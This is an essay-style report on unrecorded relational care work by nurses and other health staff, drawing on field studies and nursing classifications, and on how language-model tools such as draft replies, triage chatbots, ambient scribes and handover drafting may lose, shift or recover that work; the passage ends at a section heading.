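# Unmeasured care work and its automation by language models

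## Care tasks, the relational work inside them, and what language models now do

Health services divide patient care into care tasks, which are units of work they can name in a record or contract, such as answering a message, triaging a call or writing a note. Nurses, receptionists, support workers and doctors carry out many of these tasks by talking or writing to somebody, and they often do much more in the process than the task's name covers. For example, a receptionist booking an appointment might hear that the caller is out of breath, or a doctor explaining a blood test might work out that the patient has stopped taking their tablets, and why.

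Relational work is the part of care that people do through a relationship: noticing, listening, reassuring, building trust, following up and taking responsibility for what happens next. It overlaps with what Davina Allen calls organising work (nurses' coordination of people, information and resources around a patient) and with what Allison Pugh calls connective labour (seeing another person and reflecting that understanding back). Unmeasured work is work that no record, metric or contract counts, whether or not anybody could count it. Much relational work is unmeasured, but some is recorded, as when a nurse writes in the notes that she spent ten minutes with a bereaved patient. Other unmeasured work, such as an hour spent chasing a lost referral letter, may involve hardly any relationship.

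When managers cannot measure good care directly, they measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. Satisfaction scores and time are common proxies. In the nursing ethics paper *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, Kimani (2026) points out that patient-experience metrics capture whether someone feels reassured or attended to, but leave out the practices that produced the feeling. Time matters here because much of the case for automation rests on released time, the staff time that automation frees. That time may go to patients, more cases or checking the software, or it may be used to cut staff.

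### An invented example: one refill, closed in four minutes

In this invented example, a woman has heart failure, which means her heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in her body. She writes to her clinic through its patient portal, the part of the electronic record system that patients can log in to, and asks for a refill of the water tablets that help her body shed the fluid. She adds that she now sleeps in a chair. The nurse who opens the message has known her for years. People whose heart failure is getting worse often become breathless when they lie flat, and some start sleeping upright, so the nurse reads the remark as a possible warning. She renews the prescription, which closes the message, and then phones the woman.

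On the phone, the nurse learns that the woman's husband has died. The woman may be sleeping in the chair because she is breathless, because she does not want to sleep in the bed alone, or both. The nurse books a visit and a weight check, since a quick gain in weight can mean retained fluid.

| What the nurse did | What the message log shows |
|---|---|
| Renewed the prescription | One refill, closed in four minutes |
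| Connected the chair with heart failure | Nothing |
| Rang the patient | Nothing (the phone system may hold the length of the call) |
| Heard about the husband's death, and listened | Nothing |
| Booked a weight check and a visit | Nothing (the clinic's diary holds two appointments, without the reason for them) |

The log is accurate, but nobody could use it to tell this nurse from a colleague who renewed the tablets in four minutes and moved on to the next message. Some of the missing work would be easy to count, because the phone system and the diary already hold traces of it that somebody could link to the message. Recognising what the chair might mean is harder to count, because it took perhaps a second, depended on years of acquaintance, and has no natural unit.

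### Four uses of language models, and how far each has spread

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) reports a survey by the physicians' network Doximity in which more than half of US physicians said they use AI of some kind every day. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, gives a headline figure of 81%, but this combines the 72% who had worked at least one AI tool into their practice with the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which doesn't involve talking with patients. Four other uses are more directly related to relational work.

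**Draft replies.** A portal message is a written message that a patient sends to a clinic through its record system. Patients sent 153% more of them in 2025 than in 2020, according to a JAMA study that Olsen reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (2026). Office visits rose as well, so the messages seem to have added to visits rather than replaced them. To draft a reply, a model reads the incoming message, and sometimes parts of the patient's record such as the latest assessment and plan, then writes an answer that a member of staff can edit, send or discard. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of such drafts, most of which tested models on simulated or anonymised messages. The live pilots ran mainly inside the inbox of Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic records,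 and often used OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

In the American Medical Association's survey, 19% of physicians used draft replies, up from 9% in 2024. Adoption was higher among health systems. Asser's *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Eliciting Insights in which 36% of 120 US systems had adopted draft replies, up 80% in a year. The two figures are compatible because a system can adopt a tool that many of its doctors never use. Staff may ignore drafts even when they appear automatically. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals at a New York health system, found that they used 19.4% of the drafts.

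**Triage chatbots.** Triage means deciding how urgent a problem is and who should deal with it. Receptionists and nurses have traditionally done it by phone or in person. A triage chatbot asks the patient about the problem, chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and ends with a recommendation or a summary for staff. The National Health Service (NHS) in England is adding such a tool to its patient app. It will direct people to a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice, or give clinicians the information they need to set priorities. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, a July 2026 announcement, the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every app user by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their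 practice in the usual ways.

The announcement rests on a trial at one GP practice in Sussex, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone and patient satisfaction held steady. Neither result measures whether the tool noticed what a receptionist would have noticed. Health leaders have questioned the evidence base, as Stan reported in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (2026). In the United States, hospitals use chatbots for scheduling and triage, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care*, a submission to the federal health department. It is hard to say how many hospitals do this. The nearest figure comes from the Eliciting Insights survey, in which 25% of systems had administrative chatbots, but that category may include a lot of appointment booking and little triage.

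**Automated follow-up calls.** Nurses often phone patients after they leave hospital to check whether wounds are healing and whether new medicines are safe to take with old ones. An automated caller holds this conversation itself and can pass worrying answers to staff. Kimani describes AI agents that already follow up with patients after discharge, monitor symptoms, encourage patients to take their medicines and respond to people who want reassurance. Hospitals have long used fixed scripts for some of this, but a model can adapt to what the patient says, and the exchange can feel like a relationship. This use is the closest to what Kimani calls engineered care, meaning systems designed to make people feel cared for without anyone taking on the responsibilities of caring.

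Automated follow-up calling is also the use with the poorest data. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) gives adoption rates from the Eliciting Insights survey for eight applications, from note-taking to insurance appeals, but not for follow-up calls. These calls are in use, but it is unclear how many patients receive them in late 2026.

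**Ambient scribes.** An ambient scribe listens to a consultation, transcribes it and writes a clinical note for the clinician to check. Shand and Morris noted in *Ambient voice technology in health care* (2026) that clinics have taken up scribes in primary care, outpatient departments and emergency departments. This use has spread the furthest of the four, though estimates of its spread depend heavily on what counts as adoption. In the Eliciting Insights survey, 68% of US health systems had adopted scribes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reported adoption at 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic in June 2025, but it counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent system had installed a scribe anywhere or was installing one.

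Counts of people are much lower. Only 28% of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions had adopted a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that only 32% of those adopters used it in more than half of their visits. Together, these shares imply that roughly 7% of the clinicians used a scribe that often.

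British figures vary just as widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs used scribes in August 2025. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs used them, in 60% of their consultations on average. The second sample was younger and more male than the GP workforce, but weighting the answers to correct for this raised the figure to 43%, so age and sex probably do not explain the gap. GPs who like scribes may have been more likely to answer a survey about them. Among current users in that sample, 28% mentioned using the software for letters, referrals or messages to patients as well as notes, and 9% mentioned help with clinical decisions.

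### Four possible fates of the unrecorded work

Suppose the clinic in the invented example now has a model draft its replies. Any of four things, or a mixture of them, could then happen to the nurse's recognition, her phone call and the two bookings. The message log could show one promptly closed refill in every case, so a reader could not tell from it which had happened.

The relational work may be lost if the model drafts a courteous confirmation that the tablets are on their way, a busy member of staff sends it, and nobody rings the woman. By the clinic's measure, the service has improved, because the message was closed in one minute instead of four. But a hurried nurse who had never met her might also have missed the remark. To judge whether anything was lost, the model should be compared with the staff who would actually have opened the message on an ordinary day.

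The work may also move to someone else. The woman's daughter notices her swollen ankles and drives her to hospital, or the woman phones a week later and a receptionist hears how short of breath she is. In both cases the work is done later, by someone whose time is not included in the clinic's figures for messages. Kimani argues that this is what usually happens in nursing, where institutions hand relational work to software and nurses remain responsible for the needs it leaves unresolved. This is a philosophical argument about who ends up responsible, and it includes no count of how often the work comes back.

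A third possibility, which there is no reason to rule out, is that the model does the work. The link between sleeping upright and heart failure is well established, and a model that processes every message alongside the patient's record could flag it for all patients, including the many whom no nurse knows well. An automated call could prompt the patient to talk about the chair and the husband. Following up is harder, because somebody has to look at the result of the weight check and act on it. Kimani argues that software can influence what happens to a patient without taking on any obligation to ensure the need is met. On that view, a model might do the noticing and even some of the listening, but a named person would still have to be responsible for the rest.

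Finally, released time may restore the work. If a scribe writes the nurse's notes, she has more time to make the phone call. Official accounts don't settle whether it will. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) suggests that scribes could let doctors spend up to a quarter more time with their patients, and also that the two or three minutes saved per consultation would free clinicians "to see other patients". In its July announcement, NHS England cited a pilot in a London emergency department that saved 47 minutes a shift, enough for each member of staff to see one more patient. Seeing an extra patient helps a crowded department, but "more time with patients" can mean spending longer with each patient or seeing more patients, and a clinician who uses all 47 minutes to see another patient gains no time for the phone call.

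*Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) reports limited evidence on how services generally spend the time. The researchers are now studying four NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and mental health services, to find out. Their main outcome is time spent on documentation. They will also look at how many patients clinicians see, and will interview up to 36 staff. They expect to publish in February 2027. They will not collect data on patients' experience, which they acknowledge as a limitation, since better contact between clinician and patient may be one of the benefits hardest to measure.

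## What field studies found care workers doing

Some researchers study care by following staff through their shifts and writing down what they do. The method is slow and produces few numbers, but an observer on the ward can see work that message logs don't record. Most of this fieldwork predates the use of language models in clinics, so it describes how people did the work without them.

### Articulation work

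Strauss and his co-authors argued in *Social Organization of Medical Work* (1985) that chronic disease and the specialised technologies for managing it had changed how hospitals run. A patient with a long illness now met many specialists, each doing a separate piece of the care. Somebody had to fit the pieces together, and Strauss's team called this articulation work. It covers everything staff do, from standard routines to improvised phone calls, so that their efforts amount to more than "discrete and conflicting bits of accomplished work". Strauss later explained in *Creating Sociological Awareness* that the ideas came from years of data and an intensive observational study in acute hospitals.

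A patient's story in Allen's lecture *seeing things differently* (2018) illustrates what can happen when this work fails. In 2008 Julie Carman injured her face, jaw and legs in a road accident on a cycling holiday, and expected to need about three months off work. Three years later she was still being treated, and serious infections had twice put her back in hospital as an emergency. She attributed the delays to a series of everyday communication failures, though she thought each member of staff would have done fine if assessed individually. "Everyone was very kind to me but no one did anything," she said. This is one patient's view of her own case, but it distinguishes kindness from getting things done, and the hospital would probably have scored well on a survey asking whether staff were kind.

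Strauss and his co-authors said little about how staff do articulation work from day to day. They wrote that the tactics doubtless had patterns, which they had not studied.

### Allen's study of 40 hospital nurses

Between March and August 2011, Davina Allen shadowed 40 nurses who cared for adults at a hospital in Wales. She interviewed them as they worked, studied the documents and objects they used, and kept a field diary of about 500,000 words. In *Care trajectory management* (2018), she divides the nurses' organising work into three parts: trajectory awareness, working knowledge and articulation. A care trajectory is the course of a patient's health and social needs and all the work that people organise around those needs.

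Trajectory awareness means keeping track of how each patient's care is progressing. This takes effort because no single person or record has all the facts. Allen's *Institutionalising emergent organisation in health and social care* (2019) describes a handover in which a night nurse presents a new patient, an 84-year-old woman who has fallen and broken her arm. The nurse says the woman lives alone but is unsure how well she copes. The ward coordinator, who worked the previous day, has spoken to the daughter and knows that the woman is no longer coping, so she needs a referral to a social worker. The information that changed the plan seems to have been only in the coordinator's memory before the handover.

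Working knowledge is information that a nurse has put into a form a particular colleague can use. Allen concluded that successful coordination depends more on giving each person the right information for the job at hand than on giving a complete handover, although people often judge handovers by their completeness. Nurses can choose the right information because they know what their colleagues' jobs involve. On one ward round, a doctor asked about a new patient, and the nurse read from her list that he had low blood pressure and sore groins, with something like a raised rash. She then mentioned that he was allergic to gluten, but immediately added that the doctor probably didn't need to know that, though the person ordering the man's lunch did. In *Translational Mobilisation Theory*, Allen notes that operating theatre staff need to know about a patient's dental crowns and when the patient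 last ate, but not about the patient's social life.

This finding casts doubt on completeness as a proxy for a good summary, whether a nurse or a model writes it. But Allen did not compare the health of patients after selective and exhaustive handovers, and selection is risky because a doctor who never hears a fact can't know that it is missing. Handovers may also do more than transfer information. *Exploring Practices During Nursing Handovers in Critical Care* (2026), an anthropological study of intensive care, found that they gave nurses a way to take part in clinical decisions. Nurses could lose that if a hospital replaced the conversation with a written summary, even an excellent one.

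Allen keeps Strauss's word, articulation, for the third part and distinguishes three kinds. Temporal articulation means getting things done at the right time and in the right order. One coordinator spent an afternoon looking ahead to Thursday's discharges so she could phone the occupational therapist and the physiotherapist and get their assessments done beforehand. Integrative articulation means making sure decisions fit together. In Allen's example, one doctor had advised on a patient's sugar drip and blood glucose checks, and then another team decided the patient could eat and drink. Each decision was reasonable, but the second might have changed what the first should be, so a nurse rang a doctor to find out.

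Material articulation is the work of making sure that supplies and equipment are available. A coordinator on her way to a coffee break met the ward pharmacist and mentioned that the ward had run out of a heart drug given by drip. The dose hadn't gone up, but she didn't want to be without the drug over the bank holiday weekend. Finding beds is also material articulation, because a hospital bed comes with particular staff, skills and machines. When a coordinator in a high dependency unit needed to move somebody out, a doctor suggested a patient with an unexplained fast heartbeat, and the coordinator immediately noted the need for monitoring. This work serves both the hospital and the patient, whose needs can conflict. Allen warns that nurses who make these trade-offs every day can come to put efficiency ahead of the patient.

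### Connective labour and the pressures on it

Most of Allen's examples involve nurses dealing with colleagues. Allison Pugh, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, studied how workers interact with the people they help. For *The Last Human Job* (2024), she talked with and observed more than 100 workers, including physicians, therapists, teachers, chaplains and hairdressers. According to Thomé's review, *The Irreducible Link* (2025), Pugh's material includes 300 hours of observation in clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory, as well as interviews with designers of AI systems.

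In an interview with Eisenberg, *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, Pugh defined connective labour as "seeing the other and having the other feel seen". She accepts that the second part can happen without a human, since people who talk to a machine often feel seen and heard, and some prefer it because it won't judge them. But she claims that nobody can automate a relationship between two human beings. This is almost true by definition, and it leaves open how much the presence of a human worker matters to a patient's recovery. Pugh's answer is partly that the relationship is worth having for its own sake, for the worker as well as the patient.

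The pressures Pugh describes arose without language models. Professionals had to record everything electronically on top of their work, which left less time for the people in front of them. Managers also introduced scripts and counted what staff did, although some cases did not fit the standard categories. In organisations run on corporate lines, Thomé explains, staff had to generate profit while technology monitored the care they gave. In organisations driven by a sense of mission, committed staff served very needy people with too few resources and were likely to burn out. A third kind of organisation gave professionals plenty of time with each client, but only rich clients could afford it.

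Pugh told Eisenberg that scripting a relationship degrades it and so leads to its automation, because managers see an encounter that is already going badly and decide that a machine might as well do it. If she is right, comparing a model with today's hurried, scripted encounter sets a low standard. The model may still be better than what patients would otherwise get, which is what a patient choosing today needs to know, but the test would provide little evidence of how the model compares with a nurse who has time.

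Pugh's evidence for this sequence comes from interviews and observation. She did not measure the same clinics before and after electronic records arrived, so she can't say how much the records reduced connection. *Patterns and Influencing Factors in the Nurse–Patient Relationship in Hospitals' General Wards* (2025), a review of earlier studies, is consistent with her account. It found that performance targets, protocols and shorter hospital stays all left nurses less opportunity to build relationships. Ambient scribes could help if data entry is a large part of the problem, but managers who count cases would still have the same reasons to fill the time saved with more cases.

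### How relational work disappears from view, and an Italian exception

Daniela DeFrino, a nurse researcher, has tried to explain why institutions overlook relational work. *What Is the Process of Relational Work of the Nurse?* (DeFrino, 2016) sets out a theory she first published in 2009. In one of her examples, a nurse notices that a patient's breathing is laboured and tells the doctor, who orders a test and finds a blood clot in the lung. The family thank the doctor for saving the patient. The nurse's observation was essential, but the diagnosis is what gets credited and recorded.

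DeFrino argues that this becomes a cycle over time. Managers and doctors don't treat relational work as work, so nurses cut it back and concentrate on tasks. They are then distressed that they can't care for patients as they think they should, and many burn out. Some leave, while others believe in relational work enough to take it up again, and the cycle restarts. She thinks hospitals could break the cycle by paying for relational work and providing enough staff to do it.

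The theory is plausible, but DeFrino derived it from a psychologist's account of women's working practices and from her own reasoning, without fieldwork. For her dissertation she interviewed 23 nurses on inpatient wards. They mostly described how they relied on one another to get through a shift, and she left the connection with burnout to future research. The evidence is better for the theory's first step, that relational work goes unrecognised. *It Doesn't Look Like Work, but it Works* (2026) reports that staff in Danish mental health wards considered sitting and talking with patients central to managing self-harm, but struggled to get anyone to see it as real clinical work. However, the staff were judging how well their own work worked, and they have an interest in it being seen as effective.

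Olive, Gastaldi and Radaelli, in *Making the invisible visible*, describe a case in which nurses did gain recognition. They followed a cardiology unit in northern Italy from April 2020 to December 2021 as it moved patients with heart failure to remote care. They held 38 interviews with managers, cardiologists and nurses, and observed the unit in three eight-hour sessions, but could not watch consultations for privacy reasons.

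Before remote care began, nurses welcomed and prepared patients but stayed out of the consulting room. They often had to ask patients afterwards what the doctor had said so that they could arrange the follow-up. Remote care created a lot of coordination work that nobody had claimed, such as helping patients set up the app, reconciling data from different systems and keeping video calls from overlapping with visits. The nurses took this on while the doctors still saw it as drudgery. They were soon also reviewing patients' home measurements and briefing the cardiologist before each call.

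Like Allen's nurses, they chose what to pass on. They reported trends in blood pressure, heart rate and weight, along with new breathlessness or swelling and problems with medicines. They left out isolated spikes, near-duplicate readings and remarks irrelevant to treatment or monitoring. In the invented example, the woman's remark that she now slept in a chair would reach the cardiologist only if the nurse, or a model preparing the brief, identified it as a possible symptom.

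When doctors suggested that IT staff do more of the data entry, the nurses said they would have to double-check it all anyway, and the idea went no further. The hospital eventually made the nurses case managers, with formal responsibility for scheduling, monitoring data and deciding which patients needed a consultation first. One cardiologist admitted that it would take months to learn what the nurses now knew. So this work can become a formal role, at least where doctors come to depend on it and don't want to do it themselves.

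Olive and colleagues studied a single unit with a head nurse and three other nurses, and did not measure whether patients' health improved. They also cite earlier studies in which nurses took on extra work from new technology without gaining any authority. *Organizing work in local service implementation* (2021), an ethnography of a municipal acute ward, also found nurses doing unclaimed work: they took charge of setting up the service, a job that the official guidelines gave to nobody. Frennert, Petersson and Erlingsdottir (2023), in *“More” work for nurses*, cite a study of remote heart monitoring in which nurses were formally assigned to teach patients to use the equipment, but also had to spend time persuading them that they could trust it. New technology can therefore create relational work as well as remove it, and a buyer who counts only the minutes saved will miss the work it adds.

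### Frequency, benefit and what a model could do

These studies can't establish how often such work occurs, because ethnographers choose the scenes that best illustrate a pattern, and a half-million-word diary doesn't supply a rate. Allen cites an estimate from other research that organising accounts for more than 70% of what nurses do. *Advancing the status of nursing* (2019) gives a similar figure, up to 70%, for the share of nursing work that is invisible. The two figures measure different things, because some organising work, such as booking a scan, leaves a record and is therefore visible. A reliable count would need agreed categories, like those in the Nursing Interventions Classification, a standard list of nurses' activities.

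Ethnography is even less able to show what the work adds to health. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar patients who received more and less of it. DeFrino cites a large body of research linking better-staffed shifts to fewer patient deaths, but points out that it doesn't explain what the nurses did to bring this about. They might have listened more, or just given medicines on time. Allen quotes a hospital's review of patient deaths in which the most common gap in care, at about 26%, was a missing or inadequate discussion of the goals of care. This suggests that important conversations often don't happen, but it doesn't establish how many deaths they would have prevented, if any.

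Allen's scenes let us guess how much of the work a model could do. The conflict between the sugar drip and the decision to let the patient eat was probably visible in the records. Software that read every order could catch such conflicts day and night, whereas the ward relied on a nurse happening to notice. The daughter's worry about her mother is harder to catch, because a model could detect it only if somebody had written it down or the model had taken the call itself. In both cases someone must then get a doctor or a social worker to act, and Allen notes that even nurses have uncertain authority to do this. In 2018 she suggested that software could generate trajectory summaries and send them to nurses' handheld devices, because piecing the information together by hand was so onerous. Language models are far better suited to that job than the software available then, but only research on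 staff who use them, such as interviews about AI tools, can show how well they do it in practice.

### Work that only patches bad organisation

Some unrecorded work exists because something else is broken. In *Healing beyond the wound* (2026), a study of people who treat chronic wounds, one worker complained about time spent "coordinating things that should already be there". Staff in the Italian cardiology unit at first switched between messaging apps, online calendars and separate video software, and a doctor sometimes missed a crucial detail buried in a chat thread. A single platform removed much of that effort, with no obvious loss to anyone. Many of Allen's nurses kept private notebooks of local knowledge because the official systems had no place for it. A good shared record would make some of those notebooks unnecessary and would also help the next nurse.

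Not every unrecorded task, therefore, is care that automation threatens. But another of the wound-care workers said that many patients would have nobody if staff did only what their jobs formally required. If a clinic automates the official task and then cuts the staff who were doing this extra work, without first finding another way to get it done, those gaps in care will remain.

It can also be hard to tell a patch from good care. Allen recalls Edward, a stroke patient in an earlier study of rehabilitation. Members of his health and social care team disagreed about what should happen to him, which complicated his care and kept him in hospital longer. But the disagreement also let people explore different points of view, and Allen and her colleagues judged that his family ended up better off for it. Someone assessing his care by length of stay would have counted the disagreement as waste.

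## What nursing records and classifications capture

The nurses Allen studied kept private notebooks for what the official systems left out. More than twenty years earlier, nurse researchers in Iowa had begun trying to give official systems a word for everything nurses do. Their project belongs to nursing informatics, the field that designs records and computer systems for nursing. Language models now write nursing notes and summarise nursing records, so any gaps in those records also affect what the models produce.

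### Discarded notes and the price of a room

To keep files slim, some hospitals used to remove nurses' notes after a patient was discharged, store them somewhere less accessible until the time limit for lawsuits had passed, and then destroy them. Bowker, Star and Spasser's *Classifying Nursing Work* quotes a standard 1990 textbook on medical records, which explained that the notes had served most of their purpose once the patient went home. Hospital accounts often left nursing out too, because they included its cost in the price of the room, and one nurse objected to this by saying that she was not a bed.

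Nurses themselves also left gaps in the records. Joanne McCloskey, who later helped lead the Iowa project, wrote in 1981 that few nurses wrote care plans, although hospital accreditation and Medicare both required them. Since at least 1917, nurses at conventions had been asking whether they were supposed to neglect their patients in order to write about them. Their concern is fair, and it counts against any remedy that would have nurses record more by hand.

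### The Nursing Interventions Classification

The Iowa group began work in 1987. McCloskey and Bulechek (1995), in *Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC)*, called the impact of nursing care "nearly invisible" and argued that nobody could study it systematically without a standard list of what nurses do. They published an alphabetical list of 336 interventions in 1992 and later built a taxonomy for them, with six domains and 26 classes by Bowker and colleagues' count. Each intervention has a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. The current edition, from 2024, has 614 interventions in 30 classes and seven domains, according to the University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview*.

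Fall Prevention is one of the more technical entries. *Integrating the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) into Education and Practice* (Butcher, 2017) reproduces it in full. It has a one-line definition, about taking special precautions with patients at risk of injury from falling, and a list of 65 activities. These include locking the wheels of a wheelchair before moving somebody, providing a nightlight, and checking that shoes fit and have nonskid soles. An inspector could verify most of the activities, though a few involve more of a relationship with patients, such as asking them how good they think their balance is.

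The entry for Humor is harder to inspect. It covers helping a patient to perceive, appreciate and express what is funny, partly to establish a relationship. In the 1990s version, its 15 activities included finding out what sort of humour the patient likes, noting whether they usually laugh or smile, and encouraging silliness. The entry classified cheerfulness as work, although hospitals had treated it as part of a nurse's personality. But humour has no clear beginning or end, because nurses joke while doing other things. If a nurse makes a patient laugh while changing a dressing, it is unclear whether she has performed one intervention or two, and what the second should cost.

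### Comparability, visibility and control

Bowker and Star attended the Iowa team's meetings and interviewed many of the nurses involved. They concluded that anyone who classifies work has to trade off comparability, visibility and control. Comparability means a term stands for the same activity in every hospital. Visibility means the classification includes work people used to overlook. Control concerns how tightly the classification governs what nurses record and do, and so how much it leaves to their judgement.

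The invented patient with heart failure shows why the aims conflict. NIC contains an intervention called Active Listening. If the nurse recorded it after her phone call, managers could see that she had listened and compare her clinic with others. They still wouldn't know she had asked about the chair. The designers could add an activity, "ask where the patient sleeps", but few patients need that question, and a nurse who has to tick it every time has less freedom to decide what to ask.

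The team's concern for respectability also influenced what the classification made visible. They left leech therapy out of the first edition, despite research on it, because they feared critics would ridicule the whole list. They added it to the second edition once they felt more secure. Several members of the group thought the list was strongest in complex physiology, the developers' own specialty, and underdeveloped in community and social-psychological nursing. The classification included relational work from the start, but its designers knew less about that work than about physiology.

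### Payment, and the risk of reassignment

The case for classifying the work is mainly about money and recognition. Bowker and colleagues argue that work missing from a hospital's information systems is at a huge disadvantage, because nobody can evaluate it, account for it or reward it. The designers took a step towards payment by attaching a time and a level of education to every entry. Bulechek and Dochterman (2003), in *Estimated Time and Educational Requirements to Perform NIC Interventions*, describe how small groups from the research team rated the 486 interventions then on the list. The groups judged that more than 70% required a registered nurse with basic education, 16% required further education, and the remaining 14% were suitable for staff such as nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses. A hospital can use the times and education levels to estimate what each intervention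 costs and ask an insurer to pay for it.

A manager who wants to cut costs can read the same ratings as a list of work to give to cheaper staff. Bowker and colleagues warn that once nursing work is divided into units, hospitals could reassign those that look unskilled. But the tasks are harder to separate in practice than on a list. A nurse helping a man to wash may notice that he is short of breath. If the hospital gives washing to an assistant, the assistant will notice and report such signs only if they know what to look for and whom to tell. Language models are now candidates for some of these tasks, and the same condition applies to them.

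Bowker and colleagues were warning about what hospitals could do, and did not count how many had done it. They wrote that the drawbacks of visibility were "as yet uncertain". McCloskey accepted that the list might cause some problems, but thought nurses were better off facing questions about cost openly, as doctors had long had to, than leaving their work tacit. Reassignment can also be sensible, since a nurse who no longer checks stock has more time for patients.

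The designers compromised by keeping the details flexible. A hospital had to adopt the labels and definitions as published but could make modest changes to the activities, and the classification contained no protocols for carrying out an intervention. According to Bowker and colleagues, this protected local autonomy and allowed for legitimate differences between hospitals. It also gave managers fewer small tasks to time and reassign. But it means that an entry doesn't show which of the 65 activities under "Fall Prevention" a nurse carried out, or what she heard during "Active Listening."

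### Why a record cannot reveal its own omissions

A new classification carries an implied claim that nothing vital will be lost, which Bowker and colleagues call largely unverifiable. To show that a record leaves something out, a critic needs evidence of the missing thing, but an archive organised by the classification holds only what the classification has a place for. If ten thousand records contain no entry for comforting relatives, nurses may not have comforted them, or may have had nowhere to record it. Presenting a list as complete makes this worse, because readers are then more likely to take a missing entry to mean that nothing happened.

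Entries in the record can also be misleading. The team that introduced NIC on computers suspected that nurses sometimes picked from the options already on the screen instead of searching for the right term. Where that happens, a count of interventions partly reflects the menu's design.

Only a second source, such as an observer, the patient or a recording, can show what nursing records omit. Researchers in home care have used recordings. *Decoding disparities* cites earlier research that found that up to 50% of the clinical risk factors patients and nurses discuss go undocumented. That is an upper figure from one kind of care, and it does not cover reassurance or trust. But risk factors are what nurses have most reason to write down, so it would be surprising if reassurance were documented more often.

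### Emotional support, teaching and coordination in current records

Nursing terminologies now have terms for relational work. NIC has classes called Coping Assistance, Psychological Comfort Promotion and Patient Education. Its classes for dealing with the health system and managing information cover part of what Allen calls organising work. The Omaha System, another nursing terminology, groups patient problems into four domains, one of them psychosocial. *Psychological Distress during Ovarian Cancer Treatment* explains that the system also sorts what nurses do into four categories, including one for teaching, guidance and counselling and one for case management. The American Nurses Association's *Principles of Nursing Documentation* also lists communications with other health professionals among the things that staff should chart promptly.

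*Nursing Knowledge Captured in Electronic Health Records* examined an electronic record with 75 fields for nursing assessments, mostly about health history and physical findings. The care plans included diagnoses, goals and interventions, but these did not clearly correspond to the assessments. The progress notes described significant events without linking them to a nursing problem, so it would be hard for a reader to tell how the nurse had interpreted them.

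Nurses' free-text notes may hold more than the structured fields in patient records. *What Can We Learn about Fall Risk Factors from EHR Nursing Notes?* searched notes on critical care patients for terms related to falls and found them for about two thirds of the patients. The notes included details about staffing and the ward environment, which structured fields don't usually capture. Language models can read such notes in bulk, so they could recover some of the work that nurses wrote down but nobody had time to count.

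### Handovers and notes that models write

The most detailed recent account of a model in this role, *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes three hospitals in Taiwan where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro began drafting written handovers in October 2024. For each section of the handover, the software fetches data from a hospital system and sends it to the model with a prompt. The sections cover the reason for admission, vital signs, test results, scans, operations, blood products, wounds, consultations and upcoming tests. No section covers the patient's mood, family or understanding of the treatment. This gap predates the model, since the old form had no such sections either.

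Nurses used to write their recommendations for the next shift in a blank box, where they could put anything they knew. The model now drafts the recommendations from the data supplied, with a general instruction not to add assumptions or inferences. That instruction guards against invented facts, but it also limits the draft to what has been charted. Allen's ward coordinator had learned something important by talking to a patient's daughter. Unless somebody had charted that conversation in a part of the record that the software uses, the draft would leave it out. The coordinator would have to add it herself, either by editing the draft or by using a second blank box that remains for anything else.

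Nurses did edit the drafts often, revising between 51% and 86% of them depending on the hospital, shift and month. Chen and colleagues logged both the draft and the final version but reported only whether a nurse had changed something. The change could be a corrected blood pressure or the addition of family details that the sections lack. They plan to compare the two versions to improve the prompts. The same comparison would be an easy way to find out what nurses know that is missing from the record.

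Studies of model-written handovers from emergency departments also found gaps. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites one in which staff reviewed the summaries and found omissions and mischaracterisations, and another in which researchers judged such notes useful but in need of careful safety evaluation. Reviewers can find omissions by checking a summary against the chart, but if the chart also lacks a fact, they will miss it unless they know the patient.

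The template affects what a nursing record captures as much as the model does. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hospital in Taiwan where nurses dictate into a mobile device and GPT-4o sorts their words into four fields: data, action, response and teaching. The teaching field gives nurses an obvious place to record, for example, that they showed a patient how to inject insulin.

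| System | Emotional support | Teaching | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Classes for coping and psychological comfort | Patient Education class | Classes for dealing with the health system and managing information |
| Omaha System | Psychosocial problems; coping skills as a target | Teaching, guidance and counselling category | Case management category |
| Model-drafted handover, three Taiwanese hospitals | No section | No section | Coming tests and consultations |
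| Dictated notes, Taiwan | No field of its own | Teaching field | No field of its own |

Software can also flag missing information. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (2026) describes a scribe that drafts incident reports as nursing supervisors in Singapore talk through what happened. If they leave out a safety-critical element, the draft shows a cue until they supply it. A handover tool could do the same for family circumstances or what the patient has understood. It would flag only missing items that were on its list, so somebody would have to think of them first.

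### Whether models inherit the gaps

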